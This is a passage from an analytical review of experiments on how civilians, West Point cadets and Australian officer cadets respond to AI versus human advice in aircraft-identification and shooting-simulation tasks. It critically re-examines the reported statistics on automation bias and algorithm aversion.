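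Respondents further to the right on the political scale also switched more often after AI advice, with a gap of about 6 points between the two ends. This fits poorly with research that links conservatism to reluctance about AI in important decisions. But the analysis covers only AI advice, so right-leaning respondents may have been more willing to switch for any adviser.

### The AI background index and the knowledge curve

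Horowitz and Kahn put the most stress on their finding about how much people already knew about AI. They scored each respondent on an AI background index with three parts. Familiarity made up two fifths of the index and measured whether people had heard or read about AI. Experience, also two fifths, covered programming and whether people had used particular applications and recognised them as AI. Knowledge made up only one fifth, because the two quiz questions were so hard that just 25 of about 9,000 respondents answered both correctly.

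The next table gives the estimated probability that a respondent switches after AI advice, with other characteristics held at their averages.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

On every measure, people with a little background in AI rely on it more than people with none or people with a lot. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. In later versions of the idea, complete novices are fairly cautious and become overconfident once they have learned a little. Someone who has used a few AI applications has mostly seen them work, while a programmer has also seen them fail.

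The shape of the curve is less certain than the table suggests. If *x* is a person's score on the combined index, from 0 to 1, the fitted equation changes the log-odds of switching (the logarithm of the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching) by

1.289*x* − 1.547*x*².

This expression is largest at *x* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three quarters of the respondents scored below roughly 0.31, so the equation places the great majority on the rising part of the curve. The averages without adjustment for other characteristics peak much earlier, near the mean score of 0.22. The estimate of 16% at the top of the scale appears to be the prediction for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest score in the data, 0.86, the equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background.

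If so, the best-informed respondents switched about as often as the least informed, but they may have chosen better when to switch. Horowitz and Kahn counted how many respondents with low practice scores who switched after AI advice had corrected an error, and how many had abandoned a right answer. The share of corrections rose with AI background, from around 50% to nearly 70%. Someone who guessed first and then switched blindly would score 50%, so this is better evidence of calibrated trust than the curve, which mixes right and wrong advice.

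There are other reasons for caution. The equation uses only about two thirds of the rounds with AI advice, because it leaves out people who gave no usable answer to questions about their politics or their attitudes to AI. Those who answered "don't know" about AI probably included many of the people with the least background in it, and the low end of the curve depends on that group. People in the middle of the index may also differ from the rest in other ways. The curve covers only AI advice, and if switching in response to human analysts followed the same curve, something other than attitudes to AI would have to explain it.

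A follow-up by Kahn and colleagues found no support for the theory on the most important question, who follows wrong advice. In a matched subsample of 702 young adults from the nine countries, combined with a military group, AI background did not predict who followed the AI's wrong advice. However, they tested only for a straight-line relationship, which could miss a curve that rises and then falls.

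### What the task leaves out

As in the Israeli experiments, no lives depended on the answers. In war, firing on a friendly aircraft and letting an enemy escape have different consequences. An operator who fears killing an allied crew might need strong advice to change "friendly" to "enemy" but very little to change "enemy" to "friendly", and an average over both kinds of switch would hide that difference.

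The adviser also gave advice only once per round, in two sentences. Respondents could not ask which feature its conclusion was based on, and they had only a description of the adviser, with no record of its performance.

The task resembles the work of an air-defence crew more than that of a commander approving a strike on a building. It has a right answer that a trained person can often see within seconds, whereas target intelligence usually concerns something decision-makers cannot see for themselves, such as whether a man belongs to an armed group.

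Horowitz and Kahn defend using civilians on the grounds that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to think they would do it differently from the public. Their own results make this doubtful. Respondents did barely better than chance during practice, and no armed force would assign people with that level of skill to identify aircraft. Those who did well during practice followed AI advice less often, so trained personnel might too. The experiment is good evidence about how people treat the two labels when they are unsure of themselves, and it provides a civilian baseline for comparison with soldiers.

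### Whether results from 2022 still hold

The respondents took part in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and many knew AI mainly as translation software, film recommendations or a voice assistant. Kahn and colleagues argue that the results remain usable because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person is still at an early stage of learning about AI. The first point is sound, but it concerns people's skill at the task, and their willingness to believe a machine may have changed since then.

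Newer experiments suggest that it has changed, at least for chatbots. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had students answer questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discuss some of them with an adviser and then answer again. The students sided with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, 83% of the time, and with a human adviser 65% of the time. This gap can't be attributed to the adviser's label alone, because the model and the humans wrote their own arguments and the model's may have been better. But it does show that the near-equality of 2022 need not hold when an AI can argue for its answers.

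Another of their experiments suggests how much the format of the advice matters. In both formats, an LLM argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt about 95% sure of. In conversation, it persuaded 42% of students to abandon the correct answer, compared with 17% when it gave a one-line hint, which is much closer to the advice in the aircraft task. Military software that only displays a classification may therefore still produce reactions like those of 2022, while an assistant that answers an officer's questions could be far more persuasive, including when it is wrong.

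Jones and colleagues also tested the effect of experience with the same adviser, which the aircraft task left out. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67% followed an adviser with a perfect record and 21% followed one that had been wrong every time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Officers who seldom learn whether a target was genuine are in the same position as the students without feedback.

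Not every recent result points to more deference. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that participants rated chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers. But participants made much the same decisions about donating money whether they had talked to a chatbot, a person or nobody.

People can also over-rely on AI in ways that switching does not measure. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) offered Americans AI-written plans for events such as a camping trip, after deleting an important step from each. Participants who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but did not check it thoroughly and missed key information. This resembles an error of omission, which the aircraft task could not detect because respondents never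 had the chance to revise an answer when they received no advice.

None of these experiments measured the knowledge curve again. If individuals move along it as they learn, the spread of chatbots should have moved many people from the cautious low end towards the peak and increased their reliance on AI. Koch (2026), however, in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reviews research suggesting that using LLMs can improve people's work while making them worse at judging their own ability, and that it flattens the usual differences in confidence between skilled and unskilled people. If so, experience with AI might no longer bring the caution that Horowitz and Kahn saw at the top of their index. Repeating the aircraft task on a new public sample could test this, but the index would need harder questions, because having used a chatbot no longer distinguishes an expert from a beginner.

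## West Point cadets on the same aircraft task

In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets, who become US Army officers when they graduate, did the same aircraft task as the civilians in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 young civilians from the 2022 experiment. The cadets switched answers less often than the civilians and were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice from the AI. They also treated AI and human advice almost identically, which is more relevant to whether officers defer more to AI than to human analysts.

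### Hypotheses and sampling

The researchers had three hypotheses. The first was that cadets would show more automation bias than comparable civilians, because the pace of battle and a lack of technical training lead officers to rely on machines. The second was that cadets would show less, because West Point teaches all its students about AI and military technology, and because cadets expect to use such tools in combat. The third was that cadets would show less algorithm aversion whichever of the first two was right, because cadets who trusted AI too much would have little aversion to it and cadets with well-calibrated trust would accept its good advice.

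The cadets came from a compulsory introductory course in international relations, so the invitation reached students in every field of study. The course director emailed 529 of them, and 236 (44.6%) completed the survey for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. The 293 who didn't complete it may have been busier, less conscientious or less interested than those who did.

The civilian group was everyone from the 2022 experiment who was 25 or younger and had attended university. This made the average ages nearly equal, at about 22 and 23, but women made up 57% of the civilians and 28% of the cadets. A smaller share of the civilians had studied science or engineering (36%, compared with 59% of the cadets).

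### AI advice compared with human advice

The next table shows how often each group switched after receiving advice, according to the text of the article.

| Adviser | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Either, described as well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Either, described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The label effect was 0.4 percentage points among cadets, with a margin of error of at least ±2 points, and 1 point among these civilians. Both differences could be due to chance. They are weak evidence of an overall bias towards automation, though Kahn and colleagues think the slightly higher rates for AI suggest one. The results do rule out a large average label effect on this task, but the average combines responses to right and wrong advice, so it could hide opposite effects. As in the full civilian sample, the label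 may have mattered little because everyone had a picture to judge.

The cadets switched their answers 54% as often as the civilians did after AI advice and 55% as often after human advice. They were therefore more reluctant than the civilians to take advice, and about equally so whether it came from an AI or a human.

Cadets did respond to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They switched 3.9 points more often for a well-tested adviser than for one still in testing, while the difference among civilians was only 0.3 points. Chance would not easily produce such a large contrast between the two groups. Kahn and colleagues see it as a sign of calibrated trust.

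In this experiment, however, the description did not indicate how reliable the advice was, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random under both descriptions. Believing a statement about testing is sensible when the testers are competent and honest, but it would not have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, whose army taught them to trust a system with a known fault.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) describes this result as cadets checking the tool's own confidence indicators. The AI in the experiment had no such indicators. It came with only a fixed sentence about testing, the same one that came with the human analysts.

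### Two sets of switching rates

The article gives two different figures for how often people switched answers. In its summary tables, cadets switched in 14% of 2,072 rounds with advice and civilians in 23% of 6,254. The text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, and the appendix does not explain the difference. Including the rounds without advice would lower the cadets' 14% only to about 12%. Counting only one kind of switch, such as switches to a wrong answer, could roughly halve the rates, but the article does not describe such a rule for these figures.

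The higher figures are probably the ordinary switching rates, because the summary table in Horowitz and Kahn's article on the full civilian sample also gives 23%, and the rates in the article's text are consistent with it. Cadets switched a little over half as often as civilians in both sets of figures, so the comparison between the groups doesn't depend on which set is correct.

The discrepancy matters more for judging how stubborn the cadets were. The advice contradicted about half of all first answers, so a rate of 14% means cadets changed their answers in roughly 28% of disagreements, while a rate of 6.5% would mean 13%.

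Both are low for people who believed the description of a well-tested adviser. Suppose a cadet is right 77% of the time, the average in the practice rounds, and thinks a well-tested AI is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the AI will be right in about 73% of their disagreements:

(0.90 × 0.23) / (0.90 × 0.23 + 0.10 × 0.77) ≈ 0.73.

Based on the information on the screen, that cadet should switch every time. But the advice was actually no better than a coin toss, so a cadet with that level of skill should never have switched. The cadets therefore look too stubborn if judged by the information they were given, but well calibrated if judged by how good the advice was.

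### How often cadets followed wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer. They counted how often respondents switched to a wrong answer the AI had proposed. Cadets did this in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

Those percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals include rounds in which the AI was right. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds had AI advice, which gives about 519 rounds with AI advice, close to the reported 516. Only about half of these can have contained wrong advice. The researchers' regression covers only the 870 rounds with wrong AI advice and complete data. The estimated probability of following that advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting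 for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes a stricter measure proposed by Goddard and colleagues, which counts the cases in which wrong output overrides a judgment that was right at first. It excludes cases in which the first answer was already wrong, because wrong advice then matches it. The next table estimates this rate by assuming that half the advice was wrong and that first answers were as accurate as in practice.

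| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to a wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rounds with wrong advice | 258 | 796 |
| Share of those rounds | 8% | 18% |
| Estimated rounds in which wrong advice met a right first answer | 199 | 414 |
| Share of those rounds | 10% | 35% |

The gap is widest on the strictest measure. Cadets started with more correct answers but lost fewer of them. Accuracy probably fell a little in the real rounds, which were harder than practice. If the cadets' accuracy fell to 65%, the rate at which they lost correct answers would rise only to about 12%.

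The cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors, so it is imprecise. In the regression, their odds of following wrong advice were about 39% of the civilians' odds, with a 95% interval from 19% to 81%. The cadets' advantage could be modest or very large, but it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Kahn and colleagues do not report how often cadets followed wrong advice from a human analyst, although the experiment produced about as many rounds with wrong human advice as with wrong AI advice. This is the most important missing number for comparing AI and human sources. If cadets also followed about 8% of wrong human advice, their errors had little to do with the adviser being a machine. If they followed only 2%, they deferred far more to the AI when it was wrong, even though the averages for the two sources are nearly equal. The researchers could settle this with data they already have.

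### Whether cadets rejected good advice

The researchers define algorithm aversion as rejecting correct advice from the AI. By their count, cadets did this in 229 of 516 rounds (44.4%) and civilians in 718 of 1,592 (45.1%). They treat the similar rates as evidence against their third hypothesis, and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice.

The counts are too high to be rejections of advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. About 258 of the cadets' rounds had correct advice. If the AI had contradicted the cadet in 229 of them, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong 89% of the time, but they had been right 77% of the time in practice. The civilians' first answers would have been wrong 90% of the time, much worse than guessing.

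The count of 229 therefore almost certainly includes rounds in which the cadet was right, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the answer. Counting these agreements as aversion inflates the rate. It also explains why the two groups look so alike. Half the advice was correct and most people kept their first answer most of the time, so any group that rarely switches will score a little below 50%.

A rough correction suggests that the groups did differ. If cadets kept their answer in 229 of 258 rounds with correct advice, they switched in about 29. If their first answers were as accurate as in practice, the AI would have contradicted a wrong answer in about 59 of those rounds, so cadets took its advice about half the time. The same calculation for civilians gives about 78 switches out of 382 chances, or a fifth. On these figures, cadets were better than civilians at both taking good advice and refusing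 bad advice, and the third hypothesis would be right.

The estimate is sensitive to small errors because it comes from subtracting two similar numbers. If 53% of the advice happened to be correct instead of 50%, the shares would rise to about 70% for cadets and 31% for civilians. The estimate also assumes that nobody switched away from a right answer when the AI agreed with it. Calculating the shares properly would require the number of rounds in which correct advice contradicted the respondent, which the article doesn't give.

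Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness: people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI. Comparing AI with human advice would help here too. If cadets ignored correct advice from human analysts just as often, their reluctance would have little to do with AI.

### What cadets think of AI

After the task, respondents rated their agreement with seven statements about AI. The table shows net agreement (the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed) for five of them.

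| Statement | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| AI is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| AI is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| AI is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

Defense One reports several of these figures as the percentage of people who agreed, which is a different quantity. A score of +36 could mean that 60% of cadets agreed and 24% disagreed.

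The last statement, that AI is more accurate than humans, is the most relevant to deference. More civilians agreed with it than disagreed, while cadets leaned slightly towards disagreeing. Despite this 33-point difference in opinion, the label effect did not visibly differ between the groups, and neither clearly favoured the AI or the analyst. One reason may be that the statement concerns AI in general, and people do not necessarily apply their general view to an algorithm that identifies aircraft.

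The researchers also combined the seven answers into a trust score from 0 to 1. Cadets averaged 0.61 and civilians 0.59, a difference the article describes as highly significant. But the test counts each person's single questionnaire ten times, once for every aircraft. Counting each questionnaire once reduces the test statistic from 5.5 to about 1.7, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. Cadets also scored higher on knowledge of AI and experience with it, and those differences remain significant after the same correction.

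The trust score did not predict who followed wrong advice. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people labelling data with AI help were less likely to correct its mistakes if they viewed AI favourably. That experiment was larger than the West Point study, so it could detect weaker relationships. Its participants also corrected fewer mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In the aircraft task, changing an answer took the same effort as keeping it, but checking a proposed target can take hours.

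### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching made the cadets better calibrated, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. All cadets follow a curriculum on AI, and the academy's theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Cadets also learn about warfighting and making decisions with serious consequences. Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest training to reduce automation bias could work, though the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The article's headline, which claims that West Pointers "can be trained" to evaluate AI better, goes further than the evidence because the study did not test anyone before and after training.

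Two of the study's results count against AI teaching as the main cause of the gap between cadets and civilians. Cadets knew much more about AI, but in the regression AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, and adjusting for it and the other measured characteristics barely changed the gap. Lessons about AI's weaknesses should reduce deference to AI more than deference to people, but cadets' switching rate was lower than civilians' by the same proportion for both. General military training in making decisions under pressure fits that pattern better, but so do explanations that don't involve training.

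Skill at the task is the strongest alternative to West Point training as an explanation. In practice, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%, about the rate expected from guessing. People who can identify the aircraft themselves have less reason to take advice. The 2022 experiment supports this explanation, because civilians with perfect practice scores followed a well-tested AI more readily than one still in testing, as the cadets had, while those with low scores treated the two alike.

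The gap remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but that adjustment is weak because five pictures are too few to measure anyone's skill. If every civilian had the same 52% chance on each picture, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 25, so about three quarters of the variation in their scores was luck. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only a small part of the effect of real skill.

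Skill also affects the regression's outcome in two opposite ways. Skilled people give in less often when contradicted, but they start with more right answers that they could abandon. Suppose one person is right 90% of the time and gives in to 15% of contradictions, while another is right 50% of the time and gives in to 27%. Both will switch to a wrong answer in 13.5% of the rounds with wrong advice, so the regression would show no effect of skill, even though the second person is nearly twice as likely to abandon a right answer when contradicted.

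Experiments in other fields also link experience to resisting wrong advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When they saw only the AI's answer and it was wrong, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and online participants 75.5%. Without AI suggestions, the groups did not differ significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%.

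Effort could explain part of the difference in skill. The civilians scored near chance in easy practice rounds, which suggests that some were not trying. They belonged to commercial survey panels, whereas the cadets were responding to a request from their course director. People who click through a survey without trying will change answers at random more often, and some of those changes will look like automation bias.

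Selection is harder to separate from training. West Point chooses its students from many applicants, and those who enrol have chosen a military career. They may have been more careful or surer of their own judgment before their first lesson. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been more diligent than the rest. The larger share of men among the cadets probably matters little. In the full 2022 sample, women switched about 3.5 percentage points more often than men after AI advice, so the different mix of sexes would account for only about 1 point of the gap in switching.

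The two groups also answered three years apart, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so any change in how young people regard AI would appear as a difference between soldiers and civilians. Kahn and colleagues accept that the spread of AI tools explains some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI. By 2025 many students had seen a chatbot give a confident wrong answer, which might have made civilians surveyed that year more careful too. But the cadets were also more reluctant to follow human analysts, which new experience with chatbots does not obviously explain.

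Nationality may also confound the comparison, because the cadets all attended an American academy, the civilians came from nine countries, and the regression does not adjust for country. Comparing the cadets with only the American civilians would remove this problem, but the result would be imprecise. If the nine countries contributed equally, only about 78 of the 702 civilians were American, and they would have received wrong AI advice in fewer than 100 of the easier rounds.

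Evidence from medicine suggests that a short course on AI would not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service. Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower than the others over all six cases. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the three flawed ones was about 28 points.

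Every doctor in the trial had been trained, so the loss may have been greater without the training. West Point could include an untrained comparison group by randomly choosing which cadets take an AI course first and giving all of them the aircraft task before the rest start it. If the course improves judgment about AI in particular, the cadets who have taken it should reject more of the AI's wrong advice while still accepting its correct advice, and their response to human analysts should change less.

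## Australian officer cadets and AI labels in a shooting simulation

Researchers at the University of New South Wales had Australian cadets decide whether to shoot a person on a screen, a task closer to killing than identifying aircraft. Unlike the West Point experiment, theirs had no human adviser. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that labels from vision AI, software that detects, tracks and labels objects in video, had no statistically significant effect on whether the cadets decided correctly. The researchers conclude that both the fears and the hopes about such software may be premature, at least in simple situations where people feel sure of what they see. However, the study's 81 cadets are too few to support much of that conclusion.

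### Gunners, clips and rules for opening fire

A pilot in 2023 used Athena AI, a commercial vision system developed in Australia. *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield* (Molloy, Huybers and colleagues, 2023) describes role players acting out scenes for the camera of a disabled remote weapon while an operator decided whether to press the firing button. According to *Gunning for an edge* (McLaughlin, 2023), participants worked without AI on one day and with it on the next, so any other difference between the days could look like an effect of the AI. The pilot suggested that labels had some influence, and the researchers designed the 2024 experiments to test this under tighter control.

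The cadets in the 2024 study were training at the Australian Defence Force Academy to become army, navy or air force officers. Each played a gunner in a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, using a remotely controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger came into view, and could shoot the stranger by aiming a crosshair with a mouse and clicking.

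In the first series of clips, the stranger came out of a cabin in military or civilian clothes, carrying a rifle or a camera. In the second, a man or a woman walked past one of the gunner's colleagues with a gun or a phone. Each series had 12 clips, because each of its four combinations appeared with a correct label, an incorrect label and no label. Each cadet saw six clips from each series, in random order. The researchers added the labels themselves, imitating Athena AI, so they knew which were wrong.

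The cadets could open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Their briefing warned that civilians in the area carried weapons, so a weapon alone did not make someone an enemy. They could also see the Red Card, a pocket card with the Australian Army's conditions for opening fire. The scoring was simpler than these rules. Shooting was correct if the stranger produced a rifle or gun, and wrong if the stranger produced a camera or phone. A companion article by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, gives an armed stranger taking aim at friendly forces as an example of what would satisfy the rules.

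In the first round, on 21 August 2024, labels made no difference to the decisions of 54 cadets. The researchers suspected that the footage was so clear that nobody needed labels, so they darkened and blurred the clips for a second round in September, with 27 new cadets. The new cadets were less advanced in their studies, and only 33% had completed the academy's course on military ethics, compared with 57% of the first group. Differences between the rounds may therefore be partly due to the change of cadets.

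### The camera that looked like a rifle

Cadets decided correctly in 77.6% of the clear clips and 69.4% of the blurred ones. Most errors came from the first series, where they were wrong in 39% of the clear clips and 51% of the blurred ones. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Promotion of OP 40* reports that many cadets shot a person holding a camera with a long lens, probably because they mistook it for the rifle in the other clips.

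The researchers fitted four statistical models, one for each series in each round, and the object the stranger carried had a significant effect in three. In the clear first series, the model predicts that cadets would decide correctly about an incorrectly labelled stranger in military clothing 94% of the time if the object was a rifle and 32% of the time if it was the camera. The exception was the clear second series, in which cadets rarely mistook the phone for a gun. According to the published coefficients, cadets did better in that series when the stranger was a man, but the paper's text describes the opposite.

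Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think the cadets hesitated to shoot. They report that in clear footage, cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. In blurred footage, the figures were 86.0% and 62.8%. But if half the clips showed an armed person, as the design implies, the two rates for clear footage should average to the overall rate of 77.6%, and they average 82.5%.

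The caption of the chart with these figures resolves the problem by showing that the results are sorted by what the cadets did. In clear footage, 96.1% of their decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of their shots were right. It follows that they shot about 94% of the armed strangers and spared only about 61% of the unarmed ones. In blurred footage, they shot about 90% of the armed strangers and spared 49% of the unarmed ones. The regression coefficients give almost the same rates. These cadets were quick to shoot, and a label correctly identifying the camera could have prevented many of their mistakes.

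### What 27 cadets can show about labels

The labels had no statistically significant effect in any of the four models. The next table shows the rates of correct decisions predicted from the published coefficients when the target is an armed stranger. The stranger wears military clothing in the first series and is female in the second.

| Clips | Incorrect label | Correct label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
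| First series, clear | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| First series, blurred | 87% | 84% | 72% |
| Second series, clear | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Second series, blurred | 96% | 95% | 97% |

In three of the rows, the cadets were nearly always right without labels, so labels could hardly improve their accuracy. In the blurred first series, the paper gives 87.3% with an incorrect label and 69.6% with no label. The second figure seems to be wrong, because the model represents the three label conditions with two linked variables and the calculation changed only one of them. Changing both gives 72%, which still leaves a gap of about 15 percentage points.

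Such a large gap can fail to reach significance because there were so few decisions. The 27 cadets made 162 decisions in this series, or about 54 for each label condition. In log-odds, the scale the model uses, removing the incorrect label changes the result by −0.96. The published standard errors imply an error of roughly 0.53 on that difference, so its 95% interval is

−0.96 ± 1.96 × 0.53, or about −2.00 to +0.08.

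If the true rate with an incorrect label was 87%, the rate without a label could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 88%. The difference was not statistically significant because this range includes 87%, but the range also includes a drop of nearly 40 points. The experiment would have had at least an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the true rate without a label was about 61% or lower.

The paper also reports statistical significance inconsistently. It marks the effect of clothing in the clear first series as significant (coefficient −0.27, standard error 0.15) but not the effect of having no label in the blurred first series (coefficient −0.55, standard error 0.31). Both coefficients are about 1.8 times their standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

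The 15-point gap may still be due to chance, because the models contain eight label coefficients and one of eight will often fall this far from zero by chance alone. Automation bias would also have produced the opposite result, since cadets who obeyed incorrect labels would have done worse with them than with no labels. If the gap is real, perhaps the labels drew cadets' attention to the object, whatever their wording.

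If cadets deferred to the labels, they would make more correct decisions with correct labels than with incorrect ones. In clear footage, they were right 78.6% of the time with correct labels and 75.9% with incorrect ones. In blurred footage, they did worse with correct labels (69.4%) than with incorrect ones (72.2%). The paper reports these rates for the first series, but they fit the averages for both series together. If every decision is treated as independent, the margin of error is about ±8 percentage points for the gap in clear footage and ±12 for the gap in blurred footage.

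These results rule out very strong deference on average, but not the level shown by the West Point cadets, who followed about 8% of the AI's wrong advice. If incorrect labels had lowered accuracy by 8 points, the study would have had about a 50% chance of detecting the drop in the clear round and about a 25% chance in the blurred round.

### Trust in one's own eyes

Dobos and colleagues suggest that people trust what they see for themselves more than second-hand information, partly because they have relied on their senses all their lives. On this account, the cadets gave the labels little weight because they felt able to judge the scene without them.

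Some of the cadets' answers support this. After each clip, they rated whether they had made the right decision. They were overwhelmingly confident even when they had made the wrong one, and incorrect labels did little to reduce their confidence. When the footage was clear and the label was correct, cadets said in 51.8% of answers that the label had not affected their decision at all.

Still, almost half reported some effect, and the share grew when the footage was poor. In the blurred round, about 62% of answers reported an effect from correct labels and 67% from incorrect ones, including 45.2% that reported a negative effect from incorrect labels. These answers do not prove that labels changed any decisions, since a cadet can find a label distracting and still make the same choice. But they suggest that cadets did not ignore the labels. Reported influence was highest in the round with the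 fewest participants.

The blur also failed to create the intended doubt. Cadets in the second round were more confident than those in the first, despite making more mistakes. These cadets seldom had doubts, so the experiment could not show whether people turn to AI when they are unsure. Several also found the 20-second clips slow, so they had time to look for themselves.

Inaccurate labels are another, perhaps better, explanation for the result. The briefing covered the limits of AI target recognition, and about half the labels cadets then saw were wrong. Many reported that they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Ignoring a system that is right half the time is calibrated trust, and even people who would readily follow a good system might ignore this one. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend trying 80% reliability next time. They could also check whether cadets followed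 the labels more often before seeing their first wrong one, although so few decisions would give only a rough answer.

Larger experiments show that advice can sway people's judgment of something in plain view. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each person received guidance that supposedly came from an AI or from humans and was correct half the time. Participants judged correctly about 76% of the time when the guidance was correct and 57% when it was incorrect. This large influence isn't visible in their overall accuracy of 66%, which was almost the same as the 67% that people had achieved without guidance in an earlier study.

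Pearson and colleagues also compared AI guidance with human guidance, which the Australian study did not. On average, participants followed wrong guidance for 17.9 of 40 faces when it came from an AI and 16.7 when it came from humans, a difference that could be due to chance. Van der Biest, Verschooren and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, likewise found that how trustworthy an adviser seemed had little influence on people's judgments of what they saw. Both results are consistent with the aircraft task, where people also had the evidence in front of them and treated AI and human advisers almost equally.

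In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Correct advice improved their decisions and incorrect advice worsened them, even though both faces stayed on the screen. Of their 12,800 decisions, about 960 were on pairs the AI had judged wrongly. Kokje and colleagues suspected that even this number was too small to detect whether showing the advice only on request reduced the harm. The Australian cadets made only about 216 decisions with incorrect labels in the clear round and 108 in the blurred one.

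Seeing the evidence for oneself therefore seems to limit AI's influence without removing it. The cadets who shot the man with the camera thought they had seen a rifle, so the limit probably depends on how clear the evidence is and on whether people notice when it is unclear.

### Moral buffering and moral deskilling

The Australian researchers discuss two moral reasons to worry about over-reliance. Moral buffering is the tendency to make decisions in ways that reduce one's guilt or shame. An operator who follows a system's advice and kills a civilian can share the blame with the software and the people who ordered its use. Moral deskilling, a term from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, is the gradual loss of the ability to make ethical decisions after leaving too many of them to machines. Someone who has lost that ability would have to rely on the system even when it was plainly failing.

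The experiments could hardly test for buffering or deskilling. Shooting an actor in a video gives a cadet little guilt to avoid, and a session of about 20 minutes is too short for anyone to lose a skill. The researchers propose telling future participants more about the consequences of a mistake, which could reveal buffering. Studying deskilling would require following the same operators for months or years and regularly testing their judgment without the AI.

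Moral buffering would not necessarily lead officers to favour AI over people, because they can also share blame with the analyst who prepared the file. But it suggests that officers might rely more on advice as expected civilian deaths rise. In the Israeli experiments on approving strikes from reported intelligence, the preference for human sources was strongest when expected collateral damage was high. If moral buffering contributed to that preference, human sources may have been the better buffer.

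### Officers who cannot see the target

Unlike the gunner, an intelligence officer usually has to judge something that even a perfect photograph would not settle. *Transcending weapon systems* (2024), an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) article on how commanders use intelligence, describes a growing number of battlefield sensors and decision-support systems that help commanders process what the sensors collect. An officer who relies on that processing may have no independent view to correct it with.

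If the cadets discounted the labels because they could see the stranger, officers who see only a file would probably give AI advice more weight. The experiment cannot confirm this, because every cadet had a picture. The results apply more directly to analysts who watch drone video with AI labels, though these analysts may watch for hours and see people only from above.

The study also cannot show whether people defer more to AI than to human analysts. Researchers could easily test this with the same clips by having a colleague report "rifle" over the radio. To learn about intelligence officers, they could also hide the stranger from some participants and give them only a written report of what the AI or the colleague had detected.

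## Laboratory studies of automated aids and robot advice

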